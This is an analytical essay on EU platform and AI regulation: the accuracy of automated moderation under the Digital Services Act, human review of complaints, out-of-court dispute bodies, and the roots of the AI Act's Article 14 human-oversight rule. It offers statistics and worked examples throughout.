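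Public authorities mostly regulate the procedure for the other 99% of decisions. A platform decides what its terms forbid, but Article 14 requires it to enforce them with regard for users' fundamental rights. Users are entitled to reasons and an appeal, whatever ground the platform gave for its decision. The Commission can demand information, reject a platform's measures against a serious risk and impose a fine. Courts and national authorities can order action against a particular illegal post, but they play no part in most removals.

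### What a platform's error rate measures

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2835* (2024) introduced a common template for transparency reports, which the largest platforms first used for the second half of 2025. For automatically removed content, platforms must report accuracy, precision and recall, and explain how they calculated each figure. Accuracy normally means the share of all decisions that were right. Precision is the share of removed posts that broke the rules, and recall is the share of rule-breaking posts that the software caught.

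Trujillo and colleagues collected the figures that platforms gave for their own systems:

| Platform | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 100% | 96% | 52% |
| Instagram | 100% | 97% | 73% |
| Snapchat | 84% | 94% | 95% |
| TikTok | 91.8% | 97.6% | 93.8% |
| X | 98.8% | 99.8% | 98.7% |
| YouTube, without advertisements | 98.9% | 86.4% | 0.15% |

YouTube's row shows how little accuracy can reveal. Suppose 10,000 posts out of a million break the rules, and software removes only 15 of those and two lawful posts. It has missed nearly all the violations, but its accuracy is still 99%, because each lawful post it left alone counts as a correct decision.

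The figures may not be comparable either, because neither the DSA nor the template specifies what platforms must base accuracy on. Agarwal and her co-authors suggest that a platform could have experts review a random sample of decisions again, count the decisions that users did not overturn on appeal, or describe accuracy only in words. The second method takes little work but is circular, because a platform that refused more appeals would report higher accuracy without correcting any mistakes.

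Article 42 requires accuracy figures to be broken down by official EU language. Without that breakdown, an overall average can hide poor accuracy in a less widely spoken language. For example, if 990,000 removals in widely spoken languages are 98.5% correct and 10,000 in Maltese are 50% correct, the overall precision is still 98%. Facebook and Instagram covered all 24 languages, while X covered seven. Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube gave figures by country instead, and Pinterest gave no breakdown. Snapchat said it generally doesn't track the language of content, or can't for some types.

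The DSA does not set a maximum error rate or require platforms to choose one in advance. Agarwal and colleagues show how appeal results could show that a platform had missed such a target. Suppose a platform promises that at most 3% of its automatic removals will be wrong. It removes a million posts and later restores 47,000 of them on appeal, using the same evidence and rules. If those restorations were correct, at least 4.7% of the removals were wrong, since some users with good cases may not have appealed. Some restorations may be mistakes, but the platform has still missed its target unless more than 36% of them are (1 − 30,000 / 47,000 ≈ 0.36).

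This method can show that a platform failed but not that it succeeded, since few restorations may only mean that few people appealed. A platform could also protect itself by promising very little, so the three authors suggest requiring it to publish the target it uses internally and explain any change. They have not tried the method on real data, but it would at least give regulators a promise to enforce, whereas they now receive a figure that a platform can't fail.

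### Decisions that may lack a label

Platforms must disclose in each statement of reasons whether they used automation. *Record Sufficiency* (2026), a study of what decision records preserve, confirms that every published statement in the Commission's database includes this information. But the database leaves out the post itself, so a researcher can't check whether the decision was right or whether a person made it.

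Researchers can still compare the database with a platform's own transparency reports. Earlier studies found that the two did not match for Facebook and Instagram, and the mismatch persisted in late 2025, when neither platform marked any statement as fully automated. X marked nearly all its decisions as not automated, although it made them almost instantly. TikTok was the most open about automation, marking 91% of its statements as fully automated.

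The totals also differ. YouTube reported taking about 30 million actions on its own initiative under its terms, but its statements in the database showed only 170,000, not counting advertisements. Half of X's statements arrived more than 30 days after the decision, and half of TikTok's more than 17 days after, although the DSA requires platforms to send them "without undue delay".

To look for signs of automation, HateAid recorded how long five platforms took to answer its reports of 301 posts that its lawyers considered illegal. It sent the reports between April 2024 and July 2025. In 2024, TikTok took exactly 30 minutes to process 62% of the reports it answered. In 2025, it took exactly 30 minutes for 36%, and many others took an exact multiple of 30 minutes. X decided 30% of reports in under ten minutes. Neither platform told HateAid that it had used automation.

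TikTok says in its transparency report that software first checks a reported post against the company's guidelines. A human moderator assesses the post's legality only if the software finds no breach. HateAid replies that this doesn't excuse the missing label. X states that people review all reports, but HateAid questions how they could do so within minutes.

The timing is stronger evidence against TikTok than against X. A moderator can recognise an obvious slur in seconds, so X's quick decisions may still have been made by people. It is hard to see why TikTok's moderators would so often finish after exactly half an hour, although a computer might release their decisions on a schedule. The Commission could settle this by requesting internal logs, which should show whether a moderator opened the post before the decision.

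TikTok's second step also seems to fail at times. Some users write insults in emojis or unusual characters that people understand but filters miss. In 2024, HateAid reported clearly illegal posts of this kind and received no decision on 71% of them within three months. If software had found no breach, a person should have reviewed the posts next, so either nobody did or TikTok never passed on the result.

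### Fewer moderators at TikTok and Meta

The number of TikTok moderators for the EU fell by 41% in the 22 months to August 2026. Israel (2026), in *TikTok y Meta desmantelan sus equipos de moderación en Europa*, reports that TikTok dismissed 300 people in the Netherlands, 150 in Germany and 300 in London in the summer of 2025. Israel also reports that on 1 July 2026 TikTok announced plans to cut 667 jobs in Ireland, 40% of its staff there. Most of those jobs were in trust and safety, the department that handles moderation. Fletcher (2026), in *TikTok considers 300 more job cuts in Ireland*, gives a lower number and quotes a TikTok spokesperson saying the restructuring would also create new roles.

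The Irish cuts may affect the people to whom authority had moved. According to the union Data-CWU, those at risk include specialists who write the rules and experts in local languages and contexts. A platform can lose many moderators and still have staff who set the software's limits and notice its mistakes, but it has less human control if it loses those staff too.

Meta is doing the same. In June 2026 it said that AI already did half of its content review, according to Hutchinson's *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI* (2026). It aimed to pass 90% for some formats by the end of the year, as The News International's *Why Meta plans to replace 90% of content moderation with AI* (2026) reports. In May it had announced 8,000 job cuts, including members of its integrity teams, according to APC's *Meta’s AI ambitions and platform integrity in South Asia*.

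Meta employees told the *Guardian* that some teams had only half or two-thirds of their former staff, and that the AI often removed posts it should have left up, particularly in languages other than English. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Meta’s Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*, reports their claims and Meta's reply that in its latest tests the newer systems made 13% fewer mistakes than humans on average and found 10% more violations, and that users could appeal.

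Both accounts could be true. For example, total mistakes could fall from 100 with human reviewers to 87 with the software, even if errors in a few smaller languages doubled. Accuracy figures for each language, before and after the cuts, would help to show whether that happened. Article 42 requires Meta to publish such figures and its staff numbers, but it sets no minimum number of moderators. Regulators who want more moderators therefore have to show that a shortage leaves a serious risk unaddressed.

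### Risk assessments and audits

Risk assessments are meant to find such shortages. The Commission and the board of national regulators use these assessments and the independent audits to write a yearly report on risks across the largest platforms. According to Agence Europe, the first report identified large risks but described the platforms' measures as effective. Automated detection was prominent among those measures, so a platform can cite more software as a way to meet its Article 35 duties.

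The Commission's finding on scam advertisements is less favourable. It said that Meta had identified the risk, but that the risk had remained largely unchanged over the company's first four yearly assessments. Meta can still contest the finding, but if it stands, four assessments and their audits were not enough to make the company fix a problem it knew about.

Audits now cover most of the largest services. KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) compares the audits of 21 platforms and two search engines. An auditor has access that outside researchers lack and could recheck a random sample of automatic removals. But the law sets no limit on errors, so even a careful auditor may only be able to confirm that a platform calculated its error rate the way it said it did. The platform also chooses and pays the auditor, though the DSA sets conditions on the auditor's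 independence.

### Enforcement in December 2026

The Commission issued its first fine under the DSA on 5 December 2025, ordering X to pay €120 million for three breaches, none of which concerned a decision by moderation software. *European Commission fines X €120 million under the Digital Services Act* (Bellissens, 2026) lists the breaches as a blue checkmark that misled users about which accounts X had verified, failings in X's advertising archive, and failings in researchers' access to data.

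A year later, on 30 November 2026, the Commission made commitments by Meta legally binding. The Brussels Times' *Meta commits to binding EU reporting measures* (2026) reports that Facebook and Instagram users will reach the form for illegal content in two clicks instead of 11 to 20, and that Meta will separate it clearly from reports about its own terms. Meta also agreed to improve its complaints system. It has four months to make the changes, which should lead to more reports under Article 16. The commitments affect how users reach Meta and what they can tell it, but don't require a person to read the reports.

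Other cases remain open. In November the European Commission (2026) announced a preliminary finding against TikTok, and Euronews' *EU tells TikTok to change 'harmful' feed over 'rabbit hole effect'* (2026) reported that officials wanted changes to the recommended-video feed. The Commission could also fine Meta up to 6% of the company's worldwide yearly turnover over scam advertisements if it confirms its findings.

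A Commission spokesperson said the investigations were taking so long because platforms had not offered strong enough commitments in the other cases. Limited staff may be another reason. In several cases, HateAid waited six to seven months just to learn that Germany's regulator, which had 24 employees for this work, had forwarded its complaint to Ireland.

The public can see little of how the Commission uses its powers. According to Fabbri (2026), in *What the EU’s X Decision Reveals About How the DSA Is Enforced*, the Commission did not publish its decision against X, which became available only because a US House committee released it. The Commission also presumes that the evidence it collects is confidential. A user can learn from a statement of reasons that software removed a post, but can't find out whether any official has checked how that software works.

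## Human review of complaints under Article 20 of the Digital Services Act

Software may remove a post on its own, but the DSA requires qualified staff to play some part in answering a user who complains about the removal. Article 20 doesn't say how large that part must be. Some lawyers think a person must consider every complaint, while others think software may answer most complaints while staff supervise the system.

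Users have six months to complain, free of charge, about a platform's decision to remove or hide a post, suspend an account or stop it from earning money. Someone who reported a post can also complain if the platform left it up. If a complaint shows that the decision was wrong, the platform must reverse it without undue delay, and it must give reasons for its answer either way. Husovec (2024), in *Principles of the Digital Services Act*, infers that platforms have to keep removed posts for the whole six months, because they could not otherwise restore them. Small firms are exempt, and the right does not cover warning labels that platforms attach to posts.

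### Two readings of Article 20(6)

Under Article 20(6), which Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)* reproduces, platforms must decide complaints "under the supervision of appropriately qualified staff". They may not decide them "solely on the basis of automated means". The argument that a person must look at each complaint runs as follows:

1. Article 20(6) applies to the decisions described in Article 20(5), which are the answers that platforms send to individual complainants.
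2. A platform may not take any of those decisions solely by automated means.
3. If software weighs a complaint and no person considers it, the platform has decided that complaint solely by automated means.
4. A person must therefore consider every complaint.

HateAid takes a similar view and describes purely automated decisions on complaints as completely prohibited. Writing in Verfassungsblog, Griffin and Stallman argue that people need only supervise the complaint system:

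1. The law asks for "supervision", and a person can supervise work without checking every piece of it.
2. Recital 58, in the DSA's introductory explanation, says that complaint-handling systems must be "subject to human review where automated means are used". It does not say this of each complaint.
3. Software that works under this kind of review does not decide complaints "solely" by automated means.
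4. Platforms may therefore let software answer individual complaints, provided that qualified staff review and correct the system.

The two sides disagree about what makes a decision "solely" automated. Griffin and Stallman's reading can explain why the law refers to supervision. If lawmakers had wanted a person to decide each complaint, they could have required staff to take the decisions. But under this reading, the ban on solely automated decisions adds very little, since any system with qualified supervisors would already comply. Griffin and Stallman also rely on a recital, which can help interpret an article but cannot override it.

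The drafting history offers some support for both sides. The European Commission's 2020 proposal contained only the ban on solely automated decisions, and lawmakers added the words about qualified staff during the negotiations. They probably meant to strengthen the safeguard, so it would be odd if the addition had weakened the ban. But they may also have wanted to explain how a platform could comply with the ban.

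In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice interpreted the word "solely" in data protection law in a case about SCHUFA, a German agency that calculates credit scores for lenders. The Court held that producing a score can itself count as an automated decision if the lender relies on it heavily, even though the lender makes the final decision. By the same logic, a complaint decision would still count as automated if the moderator always accepted the software's recommendation. The analogy is imperfect because lawmakers expected heavy automation in the field the DSA regulates.

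Other commentators read Article 20 as giving platforms more choice. The legal scholar Pietro Ortolani thinks the wording allows anything from trained moderators to a court-like body such as Meta's Oversight Board. Husovec writes that people must oversee the decisions and that users should at least receive a proper response to their objections. Suppose a platform removes a photograph of a swastika, and the user complains that it shows a museum exhibit. A reply that only repeats the rule against hate symbols would not meet Husovec's standard, even if a person wrote it.

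The text seems to me to favour some human involvement in each decision, because Article 20(6) is about decisions and the recital is not binding. That would not guarantee much control, since a moderator could comply by glancing at each complaint for a few seconds. Griffin and Stallman read the provision as moving authority to the staff who study the system, on condition that reviewers can see what triggered the software and that their corrections change how it decides in future. For example, if software mistakes news reports about terrorism for recruitment propaganda, a reviewer should identify the features that distinguish them, and engineers should use those features to retrain it. Without such conditions, supervision could be little more than nominal.

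### 45 million complaints in six months

According to the European Commission, users contested 165 million moderation decisions in the DSA's first two years, and platforms reversed almost 50 million of them (30%). Maynard's *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers* adds up the largest platforms' own reports for the second half of 2025. Platforms that disclosed outcomes decided 45.3 million complaints in those six months and fully or partly reversed 17.7 million decisions (39.1%).

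| Service | Complaints, second half of 2025 | Reversed |
|---|---|---|
| TikTok | 15.4 million | 46.2% |
| Facebook and Instagram together | 15.3 million | 36% |
| YouTube | 7.0 million | 9.6% |
| Google Shopping | 2.3 million | 90.3% |
| SHEIN | 0.5 million | 93.5% |
| Amazon | 0.4 million | 67.1% |
| Snapchat | 0.1 million | 11.8% |

The official total of 165 million complaints over two years averages about 41 million every six months, which is consistent with Maynard's volume. The services that Maynard lists individually add up to only 41.2 million, about 4 million short of the stated total, and Maynard does not explain the gap. The gap makes little difference to the overall reversal rate, because the listed services alone reversed about 39% of their decisions.

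The 39% rate is harder to reconcile with the Commission's 30%. Platforms may have reversed decisions more often in late 2025 than before, or the two counts may cover different complaints. Google Search reported another 17.8 million complaints but no outcomes, so Maynard left them out of the rate. Counting them as complaints without a reversal lowers it to 28%. The Commission published a single rate for the two years, which doesn't show which explanation is right.

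The marketplaces' high reversal rates probably have a different cause from TikTok's. A marketplace may remove a shop's listing because a document is missing, then restore it when the shop supplies the document with its complaint. The marketplace would record a reversal even if its first decision was reasonable given the information it had.

### What a reversal rate leaves out

A reversal doesn't show that a person looked at the complaint, because a platform could reverse decisions automatically. It could run the post through a second, more accurate classifier, or restore any post its software had been unsure about.

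The reversal rate doesn't show whether the reviews were right either. Suppose a platform receives 1,000 complaints, and 400 of the original decisions were mistakes. If software reverses 40% of the decisions at random, it will correct about 160 mistakes, leave 240 in place and wrongly reverse 240 good decisions, so about 480 of the 1,000 answers will be wrong. If another platform made only 100 mistakes in 1,000 contested decisions, and careful reviewers reverse only those, it will report a reversal rate of 10% and every answer will be right. YouTube's low rate could reflect accurate first decisions or a reluctance to admit mistakes.

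The figures also combine complaints from people whose posts a platform removed with complaints from people who wanted a post removed. HateAid tested only the second kind, filing 134 internal complaints about posts that its lawyers considered illegal and that platforms had left up. The success rate fell from 24% in 2024 to 7.2% in 2025. TikTok and Instagram accepted none of the complaints in 2025, although TikTok reversed 46% of all contested decisions in the second half of that year. HateAid's sample was small and not representative, but the contrast suggests that it may be much easier to get a post restored than to get one removed.

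Meta's platforms answered HateAid's complaints faster as the success rate fell. In 2024 Facebook took more than a week to answer half of the complaints, and 37.5% of them succeeded. In 2025 it answered 94% within three days, and 6% succeeded. Meta might have automated more of the work, given moderators less time or received weaker complaints. Speed alone can't show which, since a person can also answer a complaint within three days.

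In 2024, TikTok answered 76% of HateAid's complaints in exactly 30 minutes, a larger share than for its first decisions on reports. This uniform timing may indicate automated decisions. Software can make a first decision if TikTok discloses it, but if software alone decided the complaints, TikTok broke Article 20(6). As with the reports, only TikTok's internal logs could confirm whether it did. X answered 88% of complaints within an hour and says people review all of them, which is possible at that speed.

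Complaint figures leave out some disputes because users cannot file them. HateAid found that YouTube offered a complaint procedure for reported videos but not for reported comments. X offered none to users whose reports under its own terms of service had failed. A platform that excludes a type of complaint can report fewer complaints, and perhaps a better record, than one that accepts them all.

### Whether people could review every complaint

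Griffin and Stallman argue that human review of every contested automated decision would be neither practical nor desirable. They quote the legal scholar Evelyn Douek, who wrote that appeals alone would overload "anything but an impractically large workforce". Maynard's figures can be used to test whether such review would be practical.

Reviewing 45.3 million complaints at one minute each would take about 755,000 hours. A reviewer on a 35-hour week works about 900 hours in half a year, so the platforms would need about 840 reviewers in total, or about 4,200 if each complaint took five minutes.

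| Time for each complaint | All platforms | TikTok | Facebook and Instagram | YouTube |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 840 | 290 | 280 | 130 |
| 5 minutes | 4,200 | 1,430 | 1,420 | 650 |
| 20 minutes | 16,800 | 5,710 | 5,670 | 2,600 |

*Full-time reviewers needed for the complaints of the second half of 2025.*

These numbers are large but not impossible. TikTok cut its EU moderators by about 2,600 between October 2024 and August 2026, nearly twice the number it would need to spend five minutes on each complaint. At €50,000 a year per reviewer, five-minute reviews would cost all the platforms together about €210 million a year.

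Platforms would need more reviewers than this calculation suggests, because it leaves no time for holidays, training or breaks from distressing material. It also assumes that any reviewer can take any complaint, but a platform needs people who read each EU language, and the few who read Maltese may have too little to do one week and too much the next. Users might also file more complaints if they learned that a person would read them. Reviewing Google Search's 17.8 million complaints at five minutes each would take about 1,650 more reviewers, though Husovec considers it unsettled how far a search engine's features count as a platform.

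Even if all this doubled the number of reviewers needed, companies of this size could hire them. A person could spend a few minutes on each complaint, although it would be impossible to review every upload individually or prepare a careful legal opinion on every complaint.

A platform could reduce the work by letting software accept complaints and having people review only those it would reject. Platforms rejected about 27.6 million complaints in late 2025, so spending five minutes on each would take about 2,600 reviewers. This approach would protect users from rejections that no person had considered. But Article 20(6) covers all decisions on complaints, including those in the complainant's favour. Accepting a complaint can also hurt someone else, for example when a user complains that a platform left up another person's post.

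Griffin and Stallman object that hurried moderators tend to accept what the software decided, which is a better objection than cost. The small expert team they propose instead would cost little. To estimate a platform's error rate to within one percentage point, with 95% confidence, the team would need a random sample of about 9,600 complaints. At 20 minutes each, four people could review them in half a year. Producing an equally precise estimate for each of the EU's 24 official languages in the same time would take about 85 people.

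A platform can combine sampling with individual review. If it could afford 1,400 reviewers for individual complaints, it could also afford another 85 to check the system by sampling.

### Meta's appeals without an explanation

A reviewer with plenty of time may still lack the information to judge a complaint. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok and Meta in breach of their transparency obligations* (October 2025) states that Facebook and Instagram users could not effectively challenge moderation decisions. A summary by the law firm Slaughter and May, *Commission makes preliminary finding that TikTok and Meta may have breached DSA*, explains that the appeals did not appear to let users give reasons or supporting evidence.

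Suppose that, to condemn a racist insult someone sent them, a user quotes it in a post, and Instagram's software removes the post. A moderator who sees only the post may not realise why the user quoted the insult. The user has no way to explain this or to submit a screenshot of the original message, if they have one. The moderator has the power to restore the post but would probably repeat the software's mistake.

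Meta has now agreed to add a text box to its appeals and let users attach up to three files, according to The Brussels Times' *EU forces Meta to streamline challenges to Facebook and Instagram moderation* (2026). The changes are due by the end of March 2027, four months after the date given in the European Commission's *Commission accepts Meta’s commitments under the DSA to simplify reporting illegal content*. Because the Commission accepted these commitments, it did not issue a final decision on whether the old appeals process broke the law. It is still investigating other parts of Meta's conduct, including scam advertisements, on which it has made a preliminary finding, and the visibility of political content.

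In *Meta bessert oberflächlich nach*, the journalist Ströbele Romero (2026) calls the improvements superficial and says that problems such as unjustified account suspensions remain. A text box helps a suspended user only if the person or system deciding the complaint considers the explanation. Reading an explanation and opening three files also takes time, so one minute per complaint, already short, will become less realistic. At five minutes each, Facebook and Instagram would need about 1,420 reviewers to handle as many complaints as they received in late 2025.

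The Commission could check whether the change works by comparing similar complaints with and without an explanation. If Meta restored 36% of posts in both groups, the explanations would probably be having no effect. If it restored many more of the posts whose complaints gave good evidence, a person or an automated system would be using what users wrote. Testers could get a clearer result by filing complaints about identical posts, explaining the context in only half of them, and seeing whether Meta's answers differed.

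### When a platform stops handling a user's complaints

Article 23 of the European Union's *Digital Services Act* (2022) requires platforms to suspend the handling of complaints from anyone who frequently files "manifestly unfounded" ones. The platform must first warn the user, and the suspension may last only for a reasonable time. During the suspension, the user may keep the account but has no right to an answer.

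In the second half of 2025, the largest platforms reported 1,654,304 suspensions for unfounded complaints, according to Maynard. YouTube accounted for 1,516,915 of them, or 92%. Together, all the platforms reported 438 suspensions for unfounded reports of illegal content and 827,144 for repeatedly posting clearly illegal content.

YouTube reported a surprisingly high number of suspensions for the number of complaints it received. It decided 7.0 million complaints in the period and rejected about 6.3 million. If each suspension followed four unfounded complaints, those complaints would account for 6.1 million of the rejections, leaving very few users who had complained once or twice in good faith and been wrong. YouTube may have counted complaints from earlier months, suspended some users more than once or taken "frequently" to mean only a few times. It might also have recorded another kind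 of restriction as a suspension.

Some limit on complaints is necessary because spammers can file thousands by computer, and the time moderators spend on them delays honest users' cases. But the platform itself decides whether a user's earlier complaints were unfounded. If its software wrongly rejects several complaints from the same user, the platform may treat those rejections as proof of abuse and refuse to consider the user's next complaint, even if it is valid.

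A regulator could ask YouTube for a random sample of suspended users and have someone outside the company reassess their complaints. If most of the complaints were spam, the suspensions would be protecting other users' access to review. If many were reasonable, a platform with a reversal rate of 9.6% would also be excluding people it should have heard.

### A second opinion from outside

A user who distrusts a platform's decision can ask an out-of-court dispute body to review it, with or without complaining to the platform first. *The Overlooked Issue Undercutting EU's Out-of-Court Dispute System* (Sullivan, Shipp and Badiei, 2026) reports that there were eleven certified bodies by September 2026. National regulators certify them for up to five years and check that they are independent and have relevant expertise. The bodies apply the law and the platform's own terms, so they can disagree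 with how a platform interprets a rule but can't change the rule.

Few users take this step. The largest platforms reported 14,989 disputes in the second half of 2025, about one for every 3,000 internal complaints they decided. The bodies decided 7,770 cases, and platforms lost 6,641 of them, or 85.5%. The Commission gives a much lower rate for the first half of the year. Bodies reviewed over 1,800 disputes about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok in that period and overturned the platform's decision in 52% of the cases they closed.

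Default decisions may explain part of the difference. A body can issue one in the user's favour if the platform does not provide the disputed post, so a default decision does not show that the platform's moderation was wrong. *Transparency Report Reveals Extent of Scams on Social Media* (2026) reports that Appeals Centre Europe, an Irish body, overturned about three-quarters of platform decisions where it was able to review the content. If a body decided 400 of 1,000 disputes by default for the user, and found for the user in 450 of the other 600, users would win 85% of all cases but only 75% of those in which someone had seen the post.

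Users who pursue a dispute this far also probably have stronger cases than those who give up, so it would be a mistake to conclude that platforms wrongly rejected 85% of all complaints. The high rate still shows that their internal review left many errors for the outside bodies to find, unless default decisions make up most of the total.

The platforms' count of disputes may be too low. Appeals Centre Europe alone received 43,000 in the year to September 2026, and more than 65,000 since it opened in November 2024. Rapid growth during 2026 could explain much of the gap, as could disputes that the centre turned away before contacting a platform. But HateAid found that one of its cases seems to be missing from X's count. X reported receiving no disputes between October 2024 and March 2025, although ADROIT, a Maltese body, said it had forwarded the case to X in that period.

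### Who pays for the second opinion

Out-of-court bodies may help more users by putting pressure on platforms than by correcting individual mistakes. Fiala and Husovec tested this idea in a laboratory game in 2018 and 2019, as Sullivan and colleagues recount. Players acted out content moderation, and some could take a disputed decision to an outside body. The complainant paid a fee large enough to matter, but if the complaint succeeded, the platform refunded the fee and paid the body. Platforms in the game made more accurate decisions when this option existed.

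In the experiment, the outside body's decision bound the platform, but under the DSA it does not. The fees also differ, because all eleven bodies are now free to users and charge the platform whether it wins or loses. The DSA allows a small user fee, but users choose which body hears their case, so a body that charges can lose them to one that doesn't. Appeals Centre Europe announced a €5 fee but never collected it. An Italian body dropped its €10 fee, and Hungary's regulator abolished a similar one in March 2026.

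Sullivan and colleagues have an interest here, since their article draws on a working group of online platforms, which pay these fees. But Husovec, who helped to develop the idea, warned of the same problem in 2024. If a platform pays the same amount whether it wins or loses, a correct moderation decision saves it no money once a dispute has begun. The dispute body earns more by taking more cases, even weak ones. However, a €10 fee could deter someone with a good case about a single deleted comment, and free access clearly benefits users with little money.

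Disputes are so rare that they put little pressure on platforms to pay for human review. In late 2025, there was about one dispute for every 1,800 complaints that platforms rejected. If a dispute settlement body charged the platform €100 per dispute, the average fee would be about 5.6 cents per rejected complaint. Five minutes of a reviewer's time would cost €2 at €24 an hour. A platform that considered only these costs would not pay for human review to avoid disputes until they became about 36 times as common.

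### Whether platforms carry out the decisions

The Commission's first draft of the DSA would have made the outside bodies' decisions binding. Several governments, especially Finland's, objected that this could obstruct access to a judge, and the final law requires platforms only to engage with the bodies in good faith. Husovec calls the result "systemically but not individually binding". On this view, a platform may reject a particular decision, but it breaks the law if it keeps ignoring decisions without a good reason. Other legal commentators think that good faith requires a platform only to take part in the procedure, which would allow it to lose every case without restoring any content.

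HateAid brought 50 cases before four bodies between October 2024 and July 2025. The bodies decided 25 of them. In 20 cases (40% of the 50), they found the post illegal and asked the platform to remove it. Platforms removed 13 of those posts (26% of the 50 cases), though in some of these cases HateAid could not confirm that the platform had acted because of the decision.

Delay was as much of an obstacle as refusal. The DSA normally gives a dispute settlement body 90 days to decide, or up to 180 in complex cases, but half of HateAid's cases were still undecided after at least 90 days. ADROIT decided none of its 11 cases, and the Austrian body RTR decided one of 14. Germany's User Rights was far more effective, with platforms removing 73% of the posts in the cases it handled. Appeals Centre Europe secured one removal, which TikTok took more than two and a half months to carry out.

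The European Commission's *Study on out-of-court dispute settlement under Article 21 of the DSA*, which outside researchers completed for it in 2026, lists five problem areas: which disputes qualify, how platforms and dispute settlement bodies exchange information, how platforms tell users about the bodies, fees, and the implementation of decisions. The study found that the system works but is still developing, and that its effectiveness depends partly on good-faith cooperation between platforms and bodies. The Commission discussed the system with the largest platforms and national regulators in October 2026. The Commission could learn more about compliance by requiring each platform to publish how many decisions it lost, how many it carried out and how long it took, with default decisions counted separately.

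## How far the EU AI Act's human oversight rule draws on trading and platform law

The trading rules and the DSA each apply to one kind of business, while Article 14 of the EU AI Act sets a single human oversight rule for every high-risk AI system, whether it ranks job applicants, scores borrowers or recognises faces. Article 14 requires a stop button, a power to reverse results and an understanding of the system's limits, all of which have counterparts in trading or platform law. Azzutti (2024), in *AI Governance in Algorithmic Trading*, writes that the Act's approach to oversight "draws inspiration from algorithmic trading regulation". The drafting history provides stronger evidence that it drew on data protection law and product safety law.

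### What Article 14 requires

The Act divides duties between a system's provider, which develops it or sells it under its own name, and its deployer, which uses it. The European Commission's *Article 14* requires the provider to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is running. Oversight must aim to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including risks from foreseeable misuse. The amount of oversight depends on the system's risks, autonomy and setting. The provider can build safeguards into the system, specify safeguards for the deployer to carry out, or do both.

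Suppose a software company sells an employer a program that ranks job applicants, and the employer asks a recruiter to oversee it. The software company must supply the program in a way that lets the recruiter do the following, as far as is appropriate and proportionate.

| Part of Article 14(4) | What the recruiter must be able to do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| (a) | Understand the system's abilities and limits, and monitor it for faults | Notice that it ranks people with foreign degrees unusually low |
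| (b) | Remain aware of automation bias | Remember that the top-ranked applicant may not be the best |
| (c) | Interpret the output correctly | Know that a score of 80 is not an 80% chance of doing the job well |
| (d) | Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | Interview someone the program rejected |
| (e) | Intervene, or stop the system so that it halts in a safe state | Stop it halfway through a batch without sending automatic rejections to the rest |

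The Act adds a rule for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces on a camera against a list of wanted people. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it. If each checker wrongly accepts one false match in ten, and their mistakes are unrelated, both will accept only one in 100. If the second checker sees the first one's answer and copies it half the time, both will accept about one in 18. The rule does not apply to policing, migration, border control or asylum if it counts as disproportionate under EU or national law. Those are some of the most likely uses of the technology, so the exception could remove much of the rule's effect.

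Article 14 mostly binds the provider. Under Article 26(2), the deployer must assign oversight to people who have the necessary competence, training and authority, and must support them. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, describe this as a split between designing a system for oversight and organising the oversight. When an employer uses a hiring program, for example, the employer chooses the recruiter who oversees it, sets the recruiter's workload and influences whether overruling the program will harm the recruiter's career.

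### From data protection law to the 2021 proposal

EU law has limited automated decisions about people since 1995. Article 15 of that year's Data Protection Directive gave people a right not to be subject to significant decisions based solely on automated processing that evaluated, for example, their creditworthiness or performance at work. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which replaced the directive in 2018, kept the core of this right in Article 22. That article allows such decisions if a contract requires them, a law authorises them with safeguards, or the person consents.

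*Legal Requirements for Human Oversight Within the AI-Act-Proposal* (Griesel and Matschak, 2025) traces how the idea passed into AI policy. In its 2018 strategy, the Commission did not use the term "human oversight", but it wanted people to be able to retrace how a system had reached a decision. In 2019 the Commission's expert group on AI published ethics guidelines that explicitly followed the right in Article 22. The group treated oversight as one safeguard among several, so more testing could make up for less human supervision.

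The Commission's February 2020 White Paper adopted the guidelines and described four forms of oversight. Each has a counterpart in trading or platform law.

| Form of oversight in the White Paper | Nearest counterpart |
|---|---|
| A person approves a result before it takes effect | A trader's approval of an order |
| The result takes effect, and a person can revise it later | An internal complaint under the DSA |
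| A person monitors the system and can correct or disable it | Real-time monitoring and the kill switch |
| Designers build limits into the system | A pre-trade control |

The White Paper illustrated the first two forms of oversight with applications for social security and credit cards, and the last two with driverless cars, rather than with examples from trading or content moderation.

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021. According to the proposal's impact assessment, preparatory work began in 2018, when the Commission set up its 52-member expert group. The proposal already contained Article 14, including its reference to automation bias.

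Product safety law shaped the Act's structure. EU law has long required manufacturers to ensure that goods such as machines and toys are safe before selling them. Laux and Ruschemeier attribute the Act's focus on providers to this approach. Machinery law is also a plausible model for the stop button, because it requires most machines to have an emergency stop.

None of these scholars cites a drafting document that links Article 14 to trading rules. Griesel and Matschak's account of the policy papers mentions the GDPR but no trading law, and Azzutti cites no such document to support the claim that trading rules inspired the article. The drafters may well have known RTS 6, since the Commission had adopted it less than five years earlier, but that does not show they borrowed from it.

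### Borrowing, common ancestry or resemblance

Without a document to settle the matter, the wording and timing of the rules are the best remaining evidence.

| AI Act | Counterpart | Likely relationship |
|---|---|---|
| Stop button, Article 14(4)(e) | Kill switch, RTS 6 | Resemblance only |
| Competent staff, Article 26(2) | Staff rules in RTS 6 and the DSA | Resemblance only |
| Power to override, Article 14(4)(d) | Complaint review, Article 20 DSA | Common ancestor in data protection law |
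| Two-person check, Article 14(5) | Second person for releasing a blocked order | Resemblance only |

A kill switch cancels orders that a firm has already sent, while a stop button halts the system that produces the results. A machine may be in a safe state once it stops moving, but a trading program may have no safe state, as in the half-finished hedge. If the drafters had started from the trading rule, they would probably have addressed results already on their way to other people, such as rejection letters waiting in a queue.

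The staff rules are similar in purpose but not in wording. RTS 6 requires a "general understanding" of the algorithms and an independent second monitor, and the DSA requires "appropriately qualified" staff. Article 26 of the AI Act also requires that overseers have authority and support, but not that they be independent of the people who want the system to keep running. Lawmakers negotiated the DSA and the AI Act partly at the same time, so one text may have influenced the other. But any law that assigns people a task is likely to require competence, so the similarity is weak evidence of influence.

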